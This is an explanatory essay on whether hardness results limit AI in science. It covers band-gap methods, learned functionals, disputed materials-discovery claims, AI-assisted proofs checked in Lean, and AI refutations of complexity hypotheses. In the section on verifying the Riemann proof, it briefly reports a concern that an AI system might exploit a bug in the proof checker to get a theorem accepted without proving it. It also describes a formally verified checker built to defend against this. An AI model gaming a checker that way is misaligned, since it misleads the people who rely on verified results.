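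Random sampling reduces the computation even more. The standard calculation sums over a huge number of pairs of electron states. Stochastic GW instead averages over a small number of random mixtures of those states, and the number needed for a given precision doesn't grow with the system. Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticGW-GPU*, estimate that the total computation grows roughly as N log N. They cite an earlier calculation with this method on 10,976 electrons that took under 2,000 core-hours, or about 16 hours on the 128-core machine, which is about ten million times faster than the table implies. Their own program handled silicon clusters with up to 35,144 electrons in minutes on about 1,000 graphics processors. These runs calculate only a few chosen energy levels, but a band gap needs only two. None of this progress came from machine learning.

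### Is 1% accuracy within reach?

The 2023 argument also included the claim that no method could calculate the gap of an arbitrary material to within 1%. That is still true. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared four versions of GW with measured gaps. The most accurate had an average error of about 0.3 eV on roughly 100 materials, whereas 1% of silicon's gap is about 0.01 eV. The amount of computation was also still a problem for this version. They tested it only on crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit, and 70 of 171 calculations failed to finish, mostly for lack of memory or computing time.

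Some of the good results depended on errors cancelling by chance. For diamond, the best version gave a band gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. The calculation leaves out atomic vibrations, which should lower the gap by about 0.4 eV, but another error of similar size offsets this omission.

The measurements are uncertain too. For beryllium selenide, the benchmark listed a band gap of 5.5 eV and the calculation gave 3.98 eV. Großmann and colleagues found that the experiment behind the benchmark value had probably measured a different transition, and a later experiment measured a gap of 3.8 ± 0.2 eV. Scuseria notes that published gaps for cobalt oxide range from 2.1 to 5.43 eV. With values that far apart, nobody could tell whether a calculation was accurate to 1%.

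The most striking recent improvement is a functional that Stefan Riemelmoser, Xun Xu and Alfredo Pasquarello of EPFL in Lausanne published in 2026. It is a hybrid, which means it includes some exact exchange, a term from wave-function theory that accounts for how electrons of the same spin avoid each other. Most hybrids use a fixed share of exact exchange, but this one sets the share from the material's dielectric constant, which reflects how strongly the electrons weaken electric fields. Its average error on 39 materials was 7%, compared with 16% for HSE, the standard hybrid for solids, and 63% for PBE. That result relies on measured dielectric constants, which don't exist for a material that nobody has made. With calculated constants, the error was 10%. Hybrids are typically 100 to 1,000 times faster than methods like GW, according to Russo.

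Percentage errors from the two studies can't be used to rank this functional against GW, because the studies used different materials and a small band gap can make the percentage error huge. For lead telluride, the best GW version gave 0.34 eV against a measured 0.19 eV, so a difference of 0.15 eV became an error of almost 80%. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the 39 materials, HSE had the smallest percentage error of the three fixed-share hybrids but the largest error in electronvolts.

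The band gap argument was therefore right about accuracy but badly wrong about running time. Its author doubted that machine learning would help, because learned models mostly imitated DFT, but did not rule it out.

### Three things a network can learn

Learned interatomic potentials imitate DFT. A potential is a function that takes the positions and types of the atoms and returns their energy, from which a program can derive the force on each atom. It does not model the electrons. Most learned potentials sum a contribution from each atom that depends only on its near neighbours, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of atoms. Developers usually train them on energies and forces from DFT calculations of small systems, then use them to simulate much larger ones.

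This saves an enormous amount of computation, but a potential can't correct an error that runs through all its training data. If a functional makes a class of oxides look too stable, so will a potential trained on its results. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about generative models trained on DFT. Developers can improve a model by retraining it on a smaller set of more accurate calculations, if they have the resources to run them. Since a potential doesn't represent electrons, it also can't predict a band gap by itself.

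Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, instead kept the equations of DFT and trained a network, Skala, to supply only X. The network starts from simple features of the density at each grid point, as fast conventional functionals do. It then passes information between the grid points around each atom and a coarser set of points, so X at one place can depend on the density elsewhere. Adding this step cut the average error roughly in half.

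Skala was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, none from DFT and mostly from wave-function methods. These methods require too much computation for large molecules but agree with experiment to about 1 kilocalorie per mole for small ones, which chemists regard as accurate enough to predict reactions. On a standard collection of 55 tests, covering molecules made mostly of elements outside the transition metals, the current version of Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole. The best hybrid in the comparison has 3.2, and B3LYP, probably the most popular hybrid in chemistry, has 6.4. Luise and colleagues left out a few functionals that had trained on parts of the tests, one of which reaches 2.5. Skala takes at most about 30% longer than a fast conventional functional on a graphics processor, while hybrids take three to six times as long as Skala.

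Skala can beat DFT because it learned from more accurate wave-function energies. It is unlikely to beat those energies on the small molecules they describe, but it can carry much of their accuracy to larger molecules. It has also improved on one part of its training data, the electron densities from B3LYP. Microsoft first trained it on these densities, paired with the accurate energies, and then briefly on densities that Skala had calculated itself. Its final densities gave dipole moments (a measure of how unevenly charge is spread) with errors more than a third smaller than B3LYP's.

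Microsoft describes the first version of Skala as suitable for main-group molecules, and The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft's Skala AI Model Joins CP2K to Improve Quantum Mechanical Simulations* lists periodic solids and liquids among the planned extensions. Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT* says developers are adding it to VASP and FHI-aims, two programs that materials scientists use heavily. Adding it to these programs doesn't supply the missing training data. The latest version was trained on only minimal data on transition metals. Producing accurate data remains an unsolved problem for strongly correlated materials, in which the electrons' motions depend heavily on one another. These materials include many of the oxides that DFT handles worst.

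Neural-network wave functions approximate solutions to Schrödinger's equation directly. The network takes the positions of all the electrons and returns the value of the wave function there, so its weights replace the table of 10⁸⁴ numbers. It needs no outside data because no trial wave function can have a lower average energy than the true lowest-energy state. A program can therefore estimate the energy from randomly sampled electron positions, adjust the weights to lower it, and repeat. Since the network isn't trained to copy another method, another method's errors don't limit its accuracy. DeepMind's FermiNet, published in 2020, was more accurate than the standard high-accuracy method for a nitrogen molecule being pulled apart.

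Kohn's count of parameters doesn't apply to such a network, for the same reason it didn't apply to James and Coolidge. The calculations still take a lot of computation. The largest molecule in the FermiNet paper had 30 electrons, and the network had to train from scratch for each molecule. Later groups have trained single networks on many molecules to share the work, but screening millions of crystals this way isn't feasible for now. A more realistic use is to produce reference data for functionals like Skala.

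### From a stable crystal to a useful material

Most large searches for new materials use learned potentials or similar networks to predict stability. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other known compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. For a new oxide of lithium and iron, these combinations include mixtures of known lithium oxides, iron oxides and other lithium-iron oxides. The energy differences can be small, so modest errors in DFT can make an unstable crystal appear stable, or a stable one appear unstable.

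DeepMind's GNoME project, published in November 2023, is the best-known search. Its programs generated candidates, partly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicted their energies. The project then checked the promising ones with DFT and added the results to the training data. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that appeared stable compared with known compounds, and about 380,000 of them remained stable when also compared with each other. The network greatly reduced the number of DFT calculations spent on poor candidates, but the final test still used DFT and was therefore subject to its errors.

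A crystal can pass that test and still be impossible to make, because the calculation doesn't identify the ingredients and temperatures that would produce it. Even a crystal that is easy to make may have no use. DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is good evidence that many of the predictions are sound. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known compounds, and some contained scarce radioactive elements. They thought the compounds shouldn't be called "materials" until somebody had shown a use for them. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the crystals that others had made, which supports the credibility of the predictions but doesn't show that the compounds are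 useful.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds. Software proposed recipes based on the scientific literature, robots mixed and heated powders, and a learned model identified the products from their X-ray patterns. When a recipe failed, the system proposed another. The team originally reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found serious problems with the automated analysis, but their most interesting objection was that the calculations behind the predictions had assumed that each type of atom keeps to its own sites in the crystal. In a hot furnace, similar atoms often trade places at random, and about two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.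 A better functional, or even an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation, would not have prevented the mistake, because the calculation would still have been for an ordered crystal that the furnace did not produce.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a human expert could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots carried out a long series of syntheses with little help. But the main claim was that the robots had made new compounds, and Leeman and colleagues' criticism of that claim looks convincing.

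The same problem came up with MatterGen, a model that Microsoft published in 2025. It proposes crystals that should have a requested property, instead of screening a list. Microsoft's collaborators asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, made one of the proposals, a tantalum chromium oxide, and measured its stiffness at 169. That is a good result for a property chosen in advance. However, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the product was a disordered compound first reported in 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data.

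Robots can also search for useful materials directly, by measuring how they perform. In 2025 an MIT team described CRESt, a system that mixed more than 900 combinations of elements over three months and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests on them. It found an eight-element fuel-cell catalyst that delivered about nine times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. CRESt used learned models to choose the next experiment, but the evidence that the catalyst works came from the tests, so neither the computation required for quantum simulation nor the errors of DFT limited what it could find.

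## Did the difficulty of proof search keep AI out of mathematics?

A mathematical proof is a series of steps from agreed assumptions to the statement being proved. A simple program can check a proof if every step is written out in full. Finding a proof is much harder, and logicians have known since 1936 that no program can determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. Some researchers inferred that AI would do little to settle the major open questions of mathematics. In 2026, AI systems helped settle several of them, including the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important.

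### Why proof search looks intractable

The number of candidate proofs grows very fast with their length. Suppose a proof starts from three axioms and each new line combines two earlier lines, where order matters and the same line can be used twice. There are 3² = 9 ways to write the first new line, 4² = 16 ways to write the second, and so on. Ten new lines give about 6 × 10¹⁶ candidates, and twenty give about 3 × 10⁴¹.

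This argument only counts possibilities, but logicians have also proved limits on proof search. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. A program can list all proofs in order of length, so it will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. If the statement has no proof, the search never ends.

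Limiting the length of proofs makes proof search solvable in principle, because there are only finitely many candidates. But deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, if one measures the work against n and the length of the statement. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. It is NP-hard because it includes satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some set of yes/no values meets a list of conditions. The claim that such values exist has a short proof exactly when it is true, and the proof gives the values and checks them.

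Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved a harsher result about whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can decide every statement in this theory, but for every large enough length n, some statement of that length takes the algorithm more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a fixed positive number. When cn reaches 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ steps. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) quotes the conclusion Rabin drew for AI in 1974, that "very often, perhaps even almost always", a fairly short statement would have no proof short enough to find in practice. The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one very hard statement of each large enough length, so "almost always" was a guess about the average case.

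Optimists had a poor record too. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1972 Lighthill cited theorem proving as a prime example of disappointed hopes.

### Would hard problems keep mathematicians in work?

The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1929 that a mechanical method for settling every statement would bring mathematicians' activities to an end. Nathan Myhrvold took comfort from the lack of such a method. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, he wrote that because some problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, people who can push back the boundary of hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. Gwern Branwen replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* by pointing to chess and Go.

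A Go program can win with imperfect moves, while a single wrong step can ruin a proof, so the comparison with games isn't exact. Even so, Myhrvold's conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorems also limit human mathematicians, unless human minds can do something that no computer can. The theorems guarantee an endless supply of questions, which is all that *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* infers from Gödel's work, but they don't guarantee that people will be better than machines at answering them.

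### Dean and Naibo's argument

The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo gave the most careful modern version of the argument. In outline, it runs:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding what follows from the axioms accurately measures how difficult that is.
2. This decision problem has very high complexity.
3. Computers that people can build cannot decide arbitrary cases of such a problem in practice.
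4. So AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions.

The first premise is the weak point, because mathematicians don't pick their questions at random. Dean and Naibo wrote that the questions people actually ask might be easier or harder than arbitrary ones, and treated this as a serious objection. They therefore examined three cases in which computers had settled open questions or improved on the best known answers.

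The oldest case is the Robbins problem, which asks whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". A mathematician had already reduced the question to finding two expressions with a certain property. In 1996 William McCune's theorem prover found them, along with a 13-line proof. The successful run took eight days and about 2.6 million attempts to rewrite one expression as another.

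In 2016, Marijn Heule and colleagues used a satisfiability solver to prove that however someone colours the positive whole numbers red or blue, at least one triple with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, will be all one colour. They turned each number's colour into a yes/no variable and required every such triple to contain both colours. The solver found a colouring that meets this requirement for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none does up to 7,825. That proof involved 3,745 variables, which have about 10¹¹²⁷ combinations. The solver excluded them in large groups, using about four years of processor time and more than 200 terabytes of memory.

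The remaining case, DeepMind's FunSearch, used a language model to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of the digits 0, 1 and 2, all of the same length, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of three in every position. The model wrote short programs that ranked the possible lists. A fixed procedure went through the lists in that order and added each one to the set unless it broke the rule. The size of the resulting set was the program's score, and the best programs went back into the model's prompt as examples. For lists of eight digits, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 members. The previous record was 496.

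Dean and Naibo called all three methods brute force, meaning that a program generates candidates and tests them without using the mathematical content of the problem. They also pointed out that the statements had a simple logical form, "there is an object with this checkable property". A program can prove such a statement by finding one example. Many famous conjectures instead claim that every number has some property, which checking numbers one by one cannot prove.

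The Riemann hypothesis is a good illustration. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread, but Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to a claim about divisors. For every positive whole number n, the sum of its divisors is at most

H + e^H ln H, with H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The divisors of 12 add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.3. A computer that checked numbers one by one would disprove the hypothesis if it found an exception, but it could never prove it this way.

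Dean and Naibo acknowledged a loophole. "There is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" is itself a statement of the simple kind, so a program could settle the question by searching through proofs instead of numbers. They thought this might be a long way off, and expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

Dean and Naibo's description of FunSearch as brute force was already a stretch. There are about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections of eight-digit lists, and FunSearch needed only about 2.5 million rounds. Dean and Naibo noticed that the successful searches had covered a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and asked whether something explained this or the researchers had been lucky.

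### From olympiads to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a silver medal. A year later, a system from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. The problems were hard, but they already had known solutions.

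On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture is about how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as more points are placed in the plane. No single arrangement of points could refute it, so the model needed an argument that covered infinitely many arrangements, and it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

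In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the announcement led to a dispute over credit. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372, some with machine-checked proofs, and reports that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the arguments. On 26 October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a statement from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus.

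On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that one week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035.

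### How the systems find proofs

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed only parts of their methods, but a Google DeepMind system from May 2026 shows one general approach. Several copies of a language model write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's compiler flags the steps that fail, and the copies try again. The full version also uses an evolutionary algorithm to keep promising attempts and vary them. It can pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, which learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

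The language model's role is similar to that of AlphaGo's policy network, which picked a few plausible moves for the search to examine. The language model tries likely steps first, so the search never has to reach most of the candidates counted above. It can also be wrong most of the time without letting a false proof through, because Lean rejects invalid proofs.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows how much easier it is to check a proof than to find one. He and Claude worked on it for months, and the Lean version has about 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

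Mathematicians still had to establish that the checking was sound. Lean checks every step with a small core program, the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem, although Breitner had not seen one try this without being asked. He therefore built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

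*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the day after Alpöge's announcement. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several checkers, including Breitner's, accepted the proof.

People contributed very different amounts to these results. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann proof, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann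 Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone than the Riemann proof, which is evidence of what an expert can do with AI.

### What the results refute

The theorems still hold, since finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis neither provides a method for settling every statement nor shows that P equals NP. The mistake was to infer from the lack of a general method that AI would not settle the statements people care about. The complexity of the general problem turned out to be a poor measure of the difficulty of the questions mathematicians choose. Those questions usually come with many related theorems and partial results, which a trained model can use.

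Dean and Naibo deserve credit for stating in advance what would count against them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* (2025), they wrote that their argument might come to look obsolete if automated methods succeeded often enough on the cases people care about. They suggested that readers could take comfort as long as no headline had announced an automated proof of a significant open question. *Philosophia Mathematica* published the final version of the paper that October. Within 13 months, AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and prove the Riemann hypothesis, both of which they had listed as examples of substantial open questions.

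They had also defended their view in advance by saying that an apparent success might turn out, on reflection, to be another brute-force search for an object. The Riemann proof does resemble their earlier cases in one way, since it is far too long for anyone to read through. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

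But length doesn't make it brute force in Dean and Naibo's sense, which requires a search that ignores the mathematical content. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Dean and Naibo had said that people typically solve famous problems using analogies and ideas from apparently unrelated fields, and the unit distance result used such ideas.

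"Brute force" could be defined more broadly, as any process that proposes ideas and tests them. A logician who commented on Dean and Naibo's summary argued that human mathematicians also search by a kind of brute force, and saw no particular reason why AI wouldn't eventually match them. Under this broader definition, calling a method brute force no longer implies that it will fail on important problems. Dean and Naibo promised a sequel on AlphaProof and other newer systems.

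A better objection is that companies publicise their successes, so the famous problems AI has solved may have been unusually easy for it. Yudkowsky thought it reasonable to suspect this of the earlier results but not of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The suspicion still applies to OpenAI's October release, since a list of solved problems doesn't show how many the company tried.

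The Google DeepMind system is a rare case with a known success rate. It attempted 353 of Erdős's problems and solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. Its failure on the other 344 doesn't show whether the search was too short or no proof exists. Better-trained models will probably solve more of them, but by Church and Turing's theorem no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists.

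## How reliable are the hardness assumptions themselves?

The proof that protein folding is NP-hard rules out a method that is fast for every sequence only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. Most limits in complexity theory similarly depend on a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that some problem needs at least a certain amount of computation. In October 2026 AI models refuted three of the most widely used hardness assumptions, and by late November they had proved two conjectures that confirm limits. The refutations have barely changed what computers can do in practice, except perhaps in cryptography.

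### Why the limits need assumptions

To prove that a problem is hard, you have to rule out every fast algorithm for it, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians have done this for a few problems, such as perfect play in Go on ever larger boards, but not for most of the problems people want to solve. Researchers therefore assume that one problem with no known fast algorithm is hard and prove that others are at least as hard.

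A simple example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about n³/6 checks. A better method takes about n² steps. It sorts the numbers and then, for each one, works inward from both ends of the list to find two others that complete the sum. For decades nobody found a method that was more than slightly faster. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^1.99 steps, or in n to any other fixed power below 2.

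If the 3SUM hypothesis is true, testing whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a line also takes about n² steps. Each number a in a 3SUM problem can be turned into the point (a, a³), and three different points of this kind lie on a line exactly when their numbers add up to zero. A fast test for lines would therefore solve 3SUM just as fast. Complexity theorists call such a translation a reduction, and they have used reductions to derive many limits from a few assumptions.

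The evidence for the assumptions was thin. In about 2024, the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing several of them, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For 3SUM, his only reasons were his own opinion and the fact that many people had failed to find a faster algorithm. He had a better reason for believing that P and NP differ, since a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for everything in NP. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to be linked to 3SUM in this way. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, had argued in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident of the strongest assumptions. He also thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, and that prediction held for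 ten years.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three yes/no variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ, or 2^(0.69n), steps. Later algorithms lowered the 0.69. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which conjectures that, for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

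On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. Both algorithms solve 3-SAT in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where the O hides a constant factor. Since log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent eventually drops below cn for any fixed c, however small. Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, OpenAI's for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The refutation also disposes of a stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, from which researchers had derived limits on tasks such as measuring how much two texts differ.

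The new algorithms do not run in polynomial time, so P and NP may still be different. Written as a power of 2, a polynomial running time nᵏ is 2^(k log n), so its exponent grows only like log n. The exponent in the new algorithms grows almost as fast as n and exceeds n^0.99 for large n.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The other refutations came earlier that month, from a single algorithm. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) solve 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which asks for the shortest distance between every two of n places, in n^2.9995 steps. The textbook method for shortest paths takes n³ steps because it checks, for each place, whether a detour through it shortens the route between every pair of others. The corresponding hypothesis was that no algorithm could solve the problem in n^c steps for any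 fixed c below 3.

Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Earlier work had reduced both problems to checking whether each link in a network is part of a triangle, meaning that some third point is connected to both of its ends. This amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only a small selection of the product's entries matters. Fast multiplication methods compute every entry, but Claude found that a program using one of them, published by Don Coppersmith in 1982, can skip the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea on other methods without success.

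Researchers had published those reductions as evidence that many problems were hard. But a reduction is also an algorithm, so a faster method for the triangle question immediately gave faster methods for a long list of problems, including a standard way of comparing RNA structures. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this a great success for their field because, they say, its main product was always the connections between problems. That's a fair description of the mathematics, but the success was less useful to anyone who had cited the hypotheses as limits.

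### What became of the limits built on them

A limit may still be real even if the assumption supporting it is refuted. The reduction from 3SUM to the points-on-a-line problem runs in one direction, so a faster algorithm for 3SUM does not by itself give a faster one for the geometric problem. Fortnow gives another example in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The best algorithm for the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, as it did in 1962, because rewriting the problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithms to help.

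Some limits have not held up, including one on cluster editing. The task is to add or remove at most k links so that a network splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Two researchers conjectured that an algorithm could do this with an exponent that grows more slowly than k, but others then ruled this out, assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now provides such an algorithm. This required a new reduction because the existing ones produced 3-SAT formulas that were too large.

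Other problems are in between. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation gives faster algorithms for finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. Nobody knows how to get the same improvement when the chosen points must also be connected to each other. The natural way to express that requirement uses about n log n variables, which is too many for the new algorithms to keep their advantage.

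Most of the remaining limits survive in a weaker form under an older assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out algorithms whose exponent is n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below 1, and the new algorithms don't contradict it. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every junction on a flat road map exactly once. ETH implied that no algorithm for this problem could have an exponent that grew more slowly than √n, while the older hypothesis implies only that the exponent can't be as small as n^0.49. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds*, recovers some of the finer distinctions from another assumption.

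Nobody designed the Satisfiability Hypothesis to fit the new results, which counts in its favour. Still, it has the same kind of support that ETH had, which is that nobody has refuted it. Gasarch suggests assuming from now on that 3SUM needs n^1.5 steps, until an AI system finds a slightly faster algorithm.

### The limits that AI confirmed

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns approximation. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and any value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, it is easy to find a solution by trying values for one variable and following the constraints from there. Subhash Khot conjectured that once a few constraints have to fail, it is NP-hard even to distinguish games where some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints from games where none satisfies 1%, provided the variables can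 take enough different values. He conjectured the same for percentages closer to 100 and 0.

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture has consequences for many optimisation problems, such as finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. One simple method repeatedly picks a link that the set doesn't touch yet and adds both of its ends. Every valid set must contain at least one end of each link picked, so the result is never more than twice the smallest possible size. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even 1.99 times the smallest size is NP-hard, so accepting an approximate answer doesn't always get around a hardness proof. But this is again a limit on the worst case, and a program may do much better on real networks.

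Experts' confidence was a poor guide to which assumptions would survive. Aaronson writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, though many of her colleagues did. ETH and the 3SUM hypothesis were widely believed. Gasarch, who had backed all four conjectures, gives himself one out of four.

VP ≠ VNP, the other confirmed limit, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the entries of a square table into one number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) products. The minus signs in the determinant allow so much cancellation that a computer can find it in a few thousand steps. Nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The number of terms can't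 explain this difference, since it is the same for both.

One measure of the gap is how large a determinant must be to express the permanent of an n by n table. Aaronson lists a proof in OpenAI's October release that this size must grow at least as fast as n³, up from n². In a later post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, both with Lean versions, that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent. This theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it applies to exact formulas. If no entry in the table is negative, a randomised method published by Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda in 2001 can approximate the permanent to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

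P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He believes that P and NP differ but doesn't expect a person or a machine to prove it in his lifetime. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he points out that nobody really understands why neural networks work so well. A reader objected that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would need to be confident that people couldn't solve the problem in centuries either. This is a good objection, and Fortnow has admitted that he failed to foresee AI models finding proofs for themselves. But he also reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the results OpenAI released on 6 October brought the question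 any closer to an answer, and that AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

### How large an input would have to be

The running times above describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm saves a factor of n²/n^1.9992 = n^0.0008, which is less than 2% for a billion numbers. The saving reaches a factor of two at n = 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For shortest paths, a factor of two requires 2²⁰⁰⁰ places. Constant factors are large in algorithms of this kind and push both figures higher.

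The gap is just as extreme for 3-SAT. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would equal n at n = 65,536, which is no better than trying every setting. It would fall to half of n only at n = 2²⁵⁶. The real algorithms are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the formula). A simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper needs more than 2^(10¹⁰) variables before it does anything other than exhaustive search.

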